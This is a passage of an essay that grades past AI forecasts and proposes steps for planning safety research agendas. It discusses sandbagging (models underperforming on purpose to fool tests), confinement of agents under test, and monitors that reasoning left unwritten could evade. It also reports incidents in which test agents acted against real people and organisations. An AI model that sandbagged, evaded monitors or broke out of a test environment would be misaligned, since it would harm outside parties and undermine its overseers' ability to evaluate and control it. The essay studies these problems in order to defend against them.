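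The 2022 survey used the same questions with mostly different researchers, and its forecasts were much less accurate. By the time Alexander graded it, AI had done nine tasks earlier than forecast and none later. The researchers expected AI to master poker in 2027, although a program had beaten top professionals in 2019. ChatGPT did five of the tasks about three months after the survey closed. The researchers had predicted that those tasks were four to ten years away, so the timing ratios are between 0.03 and 0.06.

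Alexander's explanation is that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current year. The typical predicted date moved three years later between 2016 and 2022. If the researchers had been predicting fixed dates, it should have stayed the same unless something changed. Picking a reasonable-sounding number of years did little harm in 2016, when the moderately hard tasks were five to ten years away.

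Alexander also praises the 2016 group for naming the exact year, 2023, in which AI would write a good school essay. That figure comes only from the respondents whom Grace and colleagues asked for a year. The rest gave the probability of success by a fixed year, which usually produced later dates. The combined forecast was 2026.

The wording mattered even more for human-level AI. In 2016 researchers gave AI an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but when asked about every *occupation*, they gave it an even chance within 122 years. Their seniority and citations did not predict their answers about tasks, but the region where they took their first degree did. Those who took it in Asia gave 30 years, and those who took it in North America gave 74.

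The forecast date for all tasks then hardly moved for six years. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the late 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022), and still 2060 in 2022. It dropped to 2047 when Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, after the release of GPT-4, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Even then, the researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. AI had solved such problems by December 2026, so the timing ratio is at most 0.12.

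Researchers' views on AI safety in 2016 were close to the White House's. Grace and colleagues showed them part of Stuart Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might pose a risk. About 70% thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63% considered that problem less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in the field.

### Stanford's picture of 2030

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence appoints a panel every few years to assess the field. The first panel, led by Peter Stone of the University of Texas, published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in September 2016. Its 17 members described how AI might affect a typical North American city, but gave no probabilities and few dates before 2030.

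The panel wrote that self-driving transport would "soon be commonplace". Robot taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but most people still drive themselves, so this forecast scores 0.5. The panel was more cautious about home robots, expecting cost and technical limits to keep them to narrow jobs such as cleaning and deliveries. That forecast scores 1 so far. The expectation that AI would assist teachers scores 0.75, the same as the hope for automated tutors in the federal plan. The panel's three scores average 0.75, with about four years left in the forecast period.

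Stone's panel came closer than the federal plan to anticipating scaling, because it identified work on making existing learning algorithms handle extremely large datasets as a major research trend. But it treated transport, teaching, medicine and entertainment as separate applications, each with its own technology, and did not foresee one model working in several of them. A route mark of 0.5 seems fair.

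On long-term risk, the panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It also thought machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own were unlikely in the near future. Ten years later, AI agents can work on a task for a day or more, but people usually set the task, so we give this forecast 0.75. But the forecast was a poor guide to when safety research should start, because research that waits for an imminent threat will probably be too late.

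### Contests to predict test scores

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, offered prizes for predicting the best AI scores on four tests by each June from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters entered through a company called Hypermind. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Steinhardt compared their first predictions with the results.

The worst error was on MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests. The best system solved 6.9% of them when the forecasting contest opened. Forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and just over 50% for June 2025, and Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure was surprisingly high. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%. AI reached roughly the level forecast for 2025 in less than a year instead of nearly four, a timing ratio of about 0.23. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from school to postgraduate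 level, forecasters predicted 57.1% and the result was 68%.

Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than forecast. Progress was slower than forecast only in recognising images altered to fool the system, a test of robustness, which is a safety property.

The result on MATH depended heavily on the deadline. On the day the forecasts fell due, Google published the system that scored 50.3%. If the deadline had been a day earlier, when the record was still about 7%, the forecasts would have looked slightly too optimistic.

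Steinhardt made predictions the following summer. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the best MATH score by June 2023 was 69.6%, near the middle of his predicted range. The MMLU result was also within his range. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well, while Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt also found that most of the expected causes of improvement had appeared, including larger models, but that the predictions had not accounted for those models also training on more data.

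A larger tournament in 2022 had 169 participants, some of them specialists and others "superforecasters" with strong records in earlier contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions settled so far. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Several systems got full marks the following year, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

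These forecasters expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The institute also found no consistent link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so we cannot yet use the results to judge whose fears about AI to trust.

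### Two individuals who did well

In December 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg published a forecast for human-level AI in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average, with a 90% chance that human-level AI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

Legg extended the growth trend of supercomputers and projected a billion billion operations a second by 2020. A machine first passed that speed on the standard test in May 2022, for a ratio of about 1.2. Legg concluded that computing power would stop being the obstacle and that the hard part was finding the right algorithms. He predicted that within ten years generative models would be powerful enough to do the job of the brain's cortex, and that reinforcement learning would supply another part of the design. Leading AI systems now use both, but the detailed guidance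 Legg expected from neuroscience mattered much less, so the route mark is 0.5.

There is no agreed threshold for human-level AI. Legg seems not to think human-level AI arrived in 2025. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, "minimal AGI" means an agent that can handle the mental tasks most people typically do. If nobody has built one yet, the ratio for the most likely year is at least 1.1, and human-level AI could still arrive within the forecast's 90% range. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave their own, stricter version of human-level AI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2025.

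Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story, in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He expected companies to enlarge their models, then improve their results by letting them run longer and work in organised groups before answering. He expected AI assistants to mature in 2026. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had extended existing trends in model size and kept asking what the obvious next step would be for a program that predicts text.

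*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like so far* (2025) grades 35 of that forecast's predictions, though the grading took only about an hour. Its yearly tallies add up to 19 right, nine partly right and seven wrong. With half a point for each partly right prediction, the average score is 0.83 for 2022, 0.70 for 2023 and 0.56 for 2024, or 0.67 overall. The 20-year roadmap's five-year milestones averaged 0.75 when they fell due, but many were vaguer, and they did not cover business or politics.

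Kokotajlo's route mark is 0.75. He was right about larger models, longer reasoning and teams of agents, and wrong that developers would train agents largely on games such as Diplomacy. Some of his dates were too late. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that AI reached human level at Diplomacy in late 2022, when he had forecast 2025, and that America limited chip exports to China in late 2022, when he had forecast mid-2024. The ratios are about 0.33 for Diplomacy and about 0.4 for the export limits. He was too early about new chip factories and about AI propaganda dividing the internet into separate political camps.

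### The forecasts that people forget

We know about these two forecasts partly because they turned out well. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. When Tesla opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, each car carried an employee to supervise it. Musk had allowed at most 1.7 years, and 6.2 had passed, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is at least 3.6.

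Most failed forecasts get far less attention than Musk's. *2025 in AI predictions* collects several, including one that AI would score 75% on a very hard exam by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2%. Kokotajlo and his colleagues were also too early when they predicted in 2025 that AI's score on a test of software repairs would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year. The best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

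Selection can make lucky forecasters look skilled. Suppose 100 people each publish ten predictions, and every prediction has a 50% chance of coming true. Any one person has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine right, but there is a 66% chance that somebody will. Readers who later discover that person's list will credit them with foresight, although nobody in the group had any skill.

Kokotajlo's record is harder to explain this way, because many of his predictions were detailed and had less than an even chance of coming true. But the predictions also depended on each other. If language models improved quickly, many predictions about spending, chatbots and agents were likely to come true together, so his 19 successes are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. He told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

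Legg faced the same objection in 2009. When a reader asked whether equally knowledgeable people would choose similar dates, Legg replied that the few who followed both neuroscience and computing trends did, but conceded this was "quite likely a selection bias". Surveys and tournaments largely avoid this problem because the organisers choose the participants before anyone knows the answers. Those participants mostly underestimated AI progress.

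### What the better forecasts had in common

**Extending measured trends** is the forecasting method with the best evidence behind it. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that continued the existing trend. The method helped Russell and Norvig with chess, Legg with computing speed, and Kokotajlo with the size of models. But a forecaster can measure the wrong trend. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy forecast the arrival of transformative AI from the cost and supply of computing power. A review by Alexander, quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that Cotra was close on spending and chip prices but expected methods to improve by 30% a year, when the true rate was about 200%. The 30% estimate came mainly from one study of image recognition. MATH had hardly any trend to extend, because the test was new and every system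 did badly on it.

Forecasters who stated probabilities still made large errors, but the probabilities made those errors quick to spot. Steinhardt learned within a year that the forecasts were too low, and then made better ones. Superforecasters seem to have adjusted too. They were more doubtful than specialists in 2022, but by spring 2026 they expected faster progress. Their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

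Writing alone probably helped Kokotajlo predict the route AI would take more than the dates. Groups can improve accuracy. In the tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's. But a roadmap committee negotiates a text rather than averaging independent estimates, and the easiest way to satisfy everyone is to include every member's subject. Kokotajlo could build a whole story on language models and leave out knowledge repositories.

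The roadmaps were typical of these forecasts on timing. The 20-year roadmap expressed doubt in 2019 that general AI would arrive within 20 years, and so did the researchers surveyed that year. The roadmaps did worse at predicting how AI would advance, averaging 0.44 on the milestones scored earlier, against 0.5 for Legg and 0.75 for Kokotajlo. But Kokotajlo had two more years of evidence than the 2019 roadmap, including GPT-3 and the first scaling laws for language models. Legg had ten years less, which makes his forecast the more impressive of the two, but a committee in 2019 had no reliable way to know that Legg's early date deserved more trust than Musk's.

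## Planning a safety research agenda in the light of this record

Someone drafting a safety agenda in late 2026 can't tell which of today's forecasts to trust either, so the agenda needs to stay useful when some of its dates and methods prove wrong. The seven steps below are in the order a drafter would need them, and each responds to a mistake in the earlier roadmaps. A reviewer can also use them as a checklist.

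### 1. State the problem without its solution

In NITRD's 2016 plan, the federal task force asked for "value frameworks that are provably resistant to self-modification". That request is out of date because engineers now train each new model from scratch, but the underlying problem remains. When an AI system helps build its successor, the successor should follow its developers' intentions at least as well as the original system does. If the plan had described the problem this way, the item would have needed no change in ten years.

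Drafters can test an agenda item by asking whether it would still make sense if researchers abandoned today's leading technique. "Keep models' written reasoning readable" would become meaningless if models stopped reasoning in words, but "make sure people can find out why a system acted" would still apply. Drafters can then list the technique under the problem as the most promising current approach, so that the problem stays on the agenda if the technique fails.

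### 2. List forecasts and funding requests separately

Readers of Gil and Selman's roadmap could not tell which abilities needed the proposed programme and which would be developed without it. Similarly, the 2016 task force's funding rule depended on a forecast about industry that the task force never wrote down.

An entry might look like this, with invented figures:

- **Forecast:** a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 companies will sell agents that work for a month without supervision.
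- **Forecast:** a 30% chance that companies will by then have published a reliable way to audit a month of such work.
- **Request:** $10 million over two years to develop one.

If the second forecast rises to 80%, the funder can drop the request and spend the money elsewhere. Someone can also score the probabilities later against what happened.

### 3. Attach work to triggers as well as dates

In 2016 the White House collected signs that would indicate general AI was approaching, but it apparently gave nobody the job of looking for them.

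A trigger is an observable event that starts or enlarges a piece of work. Someone has to check for it on a schedule, and the response has to be decided in advance. The trigger also has to precede the harm by at least as long as the research takes. If the research takes three years, a trigger that comes one year before the harm is two years late, so drafters should choose an ability that appears well before the dangerous one. For research on systems whose behaviour drifts as they learn, a good trigger might be the first widely used assistant whose network keeps changing after release.

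Test scores alone are risky triggers, because a model may do badly on purpose. *Our Research Agenda*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes three forms of this "sandbagging". A model might misbehave too rarely for a small test to catch, wait until a date after testing has probably finished, or underperform when it recognises a test. It is safer to pair each score with an event outside the laboratory, such as a product going on sale or an incident, and to act on whichever comes first.

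### 4. Plan for at least two speeds of progress

The time until a problem arrives is the forecast time multiplied by the timing ratio. At a ratio of 0.3, a problem forecast for ten years from now, in December 2036, arrives in three years, in December 2029.

| Years forecast | Ratio 0.3 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 15 |

The CCC's ten-year conversation milestone had a ratio of about 0.3 on the looser reading, and its overdue robot milestones have ratios of at least about 1.5. The plan should work if progress runs at either speed, though neither is a prediction.

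Suppose a problem is expected in ten years and the research needed for it takes four. On that schedule, the research can wait until year six. Suppose also that the funder gives a 30% chance to a fast case, in which the problem arrives in three years, and a 70% chance to the scheduled case. If work starts today, it finishes one year late in the fast case and six years early in the scheduled case, so the expected delay is 0.3 × 1, or 0.3 years. If work starts in year six, it finishes seven years late in the fast case and on time in the scheduled case, so the expected delay is 0.3 × 7, or 2.1 years.

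If research starts early, some of the results will be out of date before anyone needs them. Early funding should therefore go to things that stay useful for longer, such as trained people, test environments and ways to measure the problem. Expensive work on a particular method can wait for the trigger.

### 5. Keep money for problems nobody has listed

The 2016 plan named nine safety problems and requests, and omitted or only partly covered five others that now occupy much of the field. Those five are 36% of the 14. An agency would struggle to defend holding that large a share in reserve for problems its agenda misses, and an agency that revises its agenda every year needs a smaller reserve than one that plans for a decade. A reserve of 10% to 20% seems reasonable, though this is a guess.

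One person should be able to commit the reserve within weeks, without a committee's approval, and nobody should be able to spend it on cost overruns. DARPA's fast track under AI Next, which awards up to $1 million within 90 days, shows that a government agency can move at about that speed.

Some funders already do part of this. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million for the new alignment organisation, including a small budget for outside grants, and another $52 million that depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. In August 2026, Thinking Machines offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service, and its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* calls the list of topics "non-exhaustive on purpose". UK AISI also invites alignment projects outside its listed problems. These invitations are useful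 only if funders still have money when an unlisted problem turns up.

### 6. Check that researchers can get the models and computing power

Funders of safety research can underestimate the demand for computing power as easily as Canada did. Safety researchers also face the difficulty that the systems they most need to study belong to companies. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* acknowledges that work requiring frontier models and a lot of computing power is often hard for independent researchers.

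Before approving a project, a reviewer should know which models it needs and what kind of access. Some experiments only require chatting with a model, while others require retraining it or reading its internal activity. The reviewer should also ask who can withdraw access and whether the researchers may publish results that the model's developer dislikes. If the terms are unsuitable, the project may still be possible with downloadable models or as theoretical work, but it is better to find out before hiring anyone.

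Grant sizes also limit what a research agenda can include. UK AISI reports that its Alignment Project, an international fund, has £27 million and has announced its first 60 grantees. If those grantees shared the whole fund equally, each would get £450,000 to cover both staff and computing. That could support a small team for a year or two, but not repeated training of large models.

### 7. Fix a date for revision, and have somebody else do the marking

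American officials in 2019 and the European Commission in 2021 both revised a plan without marking the old one.

Someone who did not write the agenda should mark its forecasts and triggers before the authors start on the next edition. That person can use the capability mark, the route mark and the timing ratio, and should publish how many items were too vague to mark. This takes little effort, and the authors learn whether their dates tend to be early or late.

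A year is probably the longest sensible gap between revisions of a safety research agenda for work that depends on the newest models. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* collects 333 responses about the next federal research plan, which is meant to cover three to five years. If events take 0.3 times as long as officials expect, one expected in three years would happen in about 11 months.

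### Rewriting the 2016 line on confinement

The task force covered confinement in one clause, which asked for research on "confinement strategies for preventing the release of systems while they are being evaluated". The table shows how the task force might have written the item in October 2016, with illustrative sums and probabilities.

| Part | Item |
|---|---|
| Problem | An AI system under evaluation must not affect anyone or anything outside the test, however the system works and whatever it is trying to do |
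| Owner | A named official at the National Institute of Standards and Technology |
| Forecast | A 10% chance that the trigger occurs by 2020, and 50% by 2026 |
| Trigger | In any country, an AI system completes a task of several unscripted steps on a live computer network |
| Work before the trigger | Design a standard test environment; train staff |
| Work after the trigger | Build the environment, lend it to other laboratories, and inspect theirs on request |
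| Test | Before each series of high-risk tests, staff who did not build the environment check every barrier, on the assumption that the system will try to cross it. They also check that a harmless staged breach raises an alarm within minutes |
| Stopping rule | After any effect on the outside world, high-risk tests stop until the owner publishes the cause and the remedy |
| Budget | $1 million a year before the trigger, $5 million a year after it |
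| Access | Laboratories that use the environment let its staff work with the same model that they are testing |
| Review | Every October, by someone outside the institute |

The trigger arguably occurred in December 2021, 5.2 years after the plan, when OpenAI described a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and followed links to answer questions. By July 2026 the item would have cost about $5 million in its first stage and $23 million in its second. The second stage would cost slightly more per year than one of the National Science Foundation's AI institutes.

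The test concentrates on the barriers because a count of well-behaved runs is weak evidence of safety. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times with several models in 2026. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to Claude Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs. The other models therefore misbehaved in one of 79 runs, or 1.3%. A laboratory testing a model with that rate would have about a 53% chance of seeing 50 clean runs in a row. It would need about 300 clean runs to be 95% confident that a model's true rate was below 1%, and the next model could behave differently. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that test environments have to prevent harm "regardless of whether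 they behave as expected".

The staged breach is there because people can be slow to notice a real one. The British institute contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but Anthropic took much longer to discover one of its own. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, then in August found a fourth, dating from January, in a set that the search had missed.

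The stopping rule follows what the institute did. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them. It resumed most of its testing about nine weeks after discovering the incident.

The item probably would have caught Anthropic's configuration error if the company and its outside evaluation partner had used the standard, because a check before each series should find such an error. It is less clear that the item would have prevented the British incident, because the institute had given its agents internet access on purpose, to match the tools a real attacker would have. Somebody would have had to decide in advance whether that realism was worth the risk, and might still have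 said yes. An American official would also have had no authority over a British institute or a private company, so the item's influence would have depended on other laboratories choosing to adopt the standard.

An agency adopting the item today would start with the second stage.

### Three current agendas

The table compares three agendas with the seven steps. The judgements are rough. The American column covers both the AI Action Plan's line on interpretability, control and robustness and the programme that resulted from it.

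| Step | Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Problems free of method | Mostly | Partly | Mostly |
| 2. Forecasts kept separate | Partly | No | No |
| 3. Triggers | Partly | Mostly | No |
| 4. Two speeds | No | Partly | No |
| 5. Reserve | No | Partly | No |
| 6. Access | Partly | Yes | Promised |
| 7. Revision and marking | Revision only | Neither has a date | Revision only |

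The Singapore Consensus began with a meeting in April 2025. Its first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), combined ideas from existing agendas with comments from more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A second meeting in May 2026 led to an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

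The update shows why frequent revision is worthwhile. The earlier version divided the field into assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them in use. After a year of growing misuse and malfunctions, the update added a fourth part, on helping society withstand failures. It also gave more space to evaluation awareness, and reported that the testing group Apollo Research could not treat its tests of one Anthropic model as reliable evidence of alignment. The update is clear about where research is not the main thing missing. On sexual images of children, for example, it describes the science as comparatively mature and lack of adoption as the main obstacle.

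They helpfully separated their forecasts from their priorities, but the dates are too loose. They wrote that a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years", which nobody could prove wrong for a long time. They called for clear red lines on loss of control, but their summary sets none. It also doesn't give any priority an owner, a deadline or a budget. It covers seven policy areas and offers little help to a funder who can afford only two and must choose between them.

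The contributors' agreement may still matter more to governments and rival companies than the detail. Kott and Perconti cite an argument that the consensus people reach while making a forecast may be more valuable than the forecast's accuracy. But the American AI researchers of 2018 and 2019 also largely agreed about common sense and knowledge repositories. A funder could use the consensus as a list of problems and write its own triggers and budgets.

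The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has the best method for finding research problems. Its staff sketch a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and treat each claim they cannot yet support as a research problem. One sketch argues that an AI agent working inside an AI company could not leak secret data. It depends on three claims: that testers drew out the model's full ability to steal data, that the safeguards work as well in real use as in the tests, and that developers estimate the remaining risk cautiously. UK AISI expects to turn many of these research problems into well-defined questions for existing fields such as theoretical computer science.

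UK AISI also comes closest to using triggers. Its researchers try to identify abilities that would defeat a safeguard, then build tests for those abilities. For instance, they plan to measure how well models can reason without writing their reasoning down, because this ability would weaken monitors that read the written reasoning. The institute does not say what score would set off a response, or who would respond.

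The institute calls its agenda a "snapshot in time" and gives no date for the next one. The agenda does not list the security of the institute's own tests as a research problem, although it says the institute cannot publish everything it works on. Its alignment work concentrates on honesty and on proofs about what training will produce. In 2026 researchers from the alignment team, including the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, helped found Resolution. The work may well go faster there, with a grant several times the size of the Alignment Project, but a reader of the agenda can't tell who is now responsible for it.

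The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* makes two one-sentence recommendations on interpretability, control and robustness. The first calls for DARPA to lead a technology programme on these subjects with the National Science Foundation and the government's AI testing centre. The second calls for officials to give them priority in the next national research plan. In September 2025 the White House listed the same subjects among its research priorities in a memo to agency heads, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025).

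DARPA, which was assigned this work, held a workshop with eight leading AI companies in January 2026 and by June had published *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university teams. That was 11 months after the assignment, far less than the wait for civilian safety grants after the 2016 plan. In the guide, DARPA sets 15 challenges and promises researchers access to the companies' models and computing power. DARPA will update it every six months, so the first update is due in December 2026.

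One of DARPA's challenges is a much better version of the 2016 line on confinement. DARPA wants secure environments for AI agents, designed on the assumption that the agent may not be trustworthy. Because checking every action would be too slow, it suggests requiring advance approval only for the riskiest ones. However, the guide gives no trigger, budget or dated result for this or any other challenge.

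DARPA justifies the programme much as the 2016 task force justified its plan, by saying that the challenges lack an immediate commercial payoff. This is a forecast too, because it assumes that companies will not do the work, and the Singapore contributors give a reason to doubt it. Casper and colleagues describe worries about the reliability and security of agents as leading obstacles to their adoption, so companies that sell agents have good reason to improve both. DARPA should write down the forecast for each challenge and drop any that industry solves first.

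The programme also covers only national security, and leaves out problems such as flattery and harm to vulnerable users. Political support for safety research may be weak. In January 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, reduced the Action Plan to three priorities, which the Wilson Center lists as removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology.

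### Objections to learning from this record

The sample is only a few roadmaps for one technology over one period, and many of the milestones were reached early for the same reason, the success of language models. Evidence from other fields suggests that forecast dates are sometimes quite reliable. Kott and Perconti mention a series of validation studies in which ten-year technology forecasts missed by one to three years on average, equivalent to timing ratios of about 0.7 to 1.3. These are reasons not to treat 0.3 as the normal ratio for AI. But most of the steps don't depend on that ratio. Naming an owner, writing forecasts down and scoring them would be worthwhile even if every ratio were close to 1, and these steps take little effort.

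Scaling may also have been a one-off surprise. Forecasters have since adjusted, and some have overcorrected, as Kokotajlo and his colleagues did about software repairs in 2025. A planner who assumes everything will come early could spend the whole budget on emergency measures and leave nothing for slower work. This is the best argument for including a slow case in step 4. It doesn't justify dropping the fast case, because AI systems that do AI research could cause another such surprise.

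The record of capability forecasts may not be a good guide to progress on safety, because a capability arrives once somebody demonstrates it, while a safeguard has to keep working against attackers and possibly against the model itself. The CCC's few safety milestones did lag behind its capability milestones. If that difference is real, planners should use a lower ratio of actual to predicted time for dangerous capabilities than for safeguards. Suppose they expect a dangerous capability in ten years and a safeguard against it in five. With ratios of 0.3 and 1.5, the capability arrives after 3 years and the safeguard after 7.5, leaving 4.5 years without protection. The possible difference between safety and capabilities therefore strengthens the case for starting early, although it also makes any particular date less reliable.

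The last objection is that precise milestones can distort research, as the annual demonstrations did for DARPA's autonomous vehicle. Safety researchers might choose problems because they will yield a measurable result by the deadline. Planners can reduce this risk by setting dates and numbers for events in the world and for the finished safeguard, but not for the research team's monthly progress. For example, the British institute's mathematical work on honesty needs a date when outsiders will read it and decide whether it should continue, but it would make no sense to schedule when each theorem will be proved.

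A team can game a published test by tuning a safeguard to pass it, and a company can stop just short of a published threshold. Keeping some test items secret helps prevent the tuning, but if the threshold is also secret, the public can't hold a company to it. Planners will probably have to publish the threshold, keep part of the test private, and change that part often.
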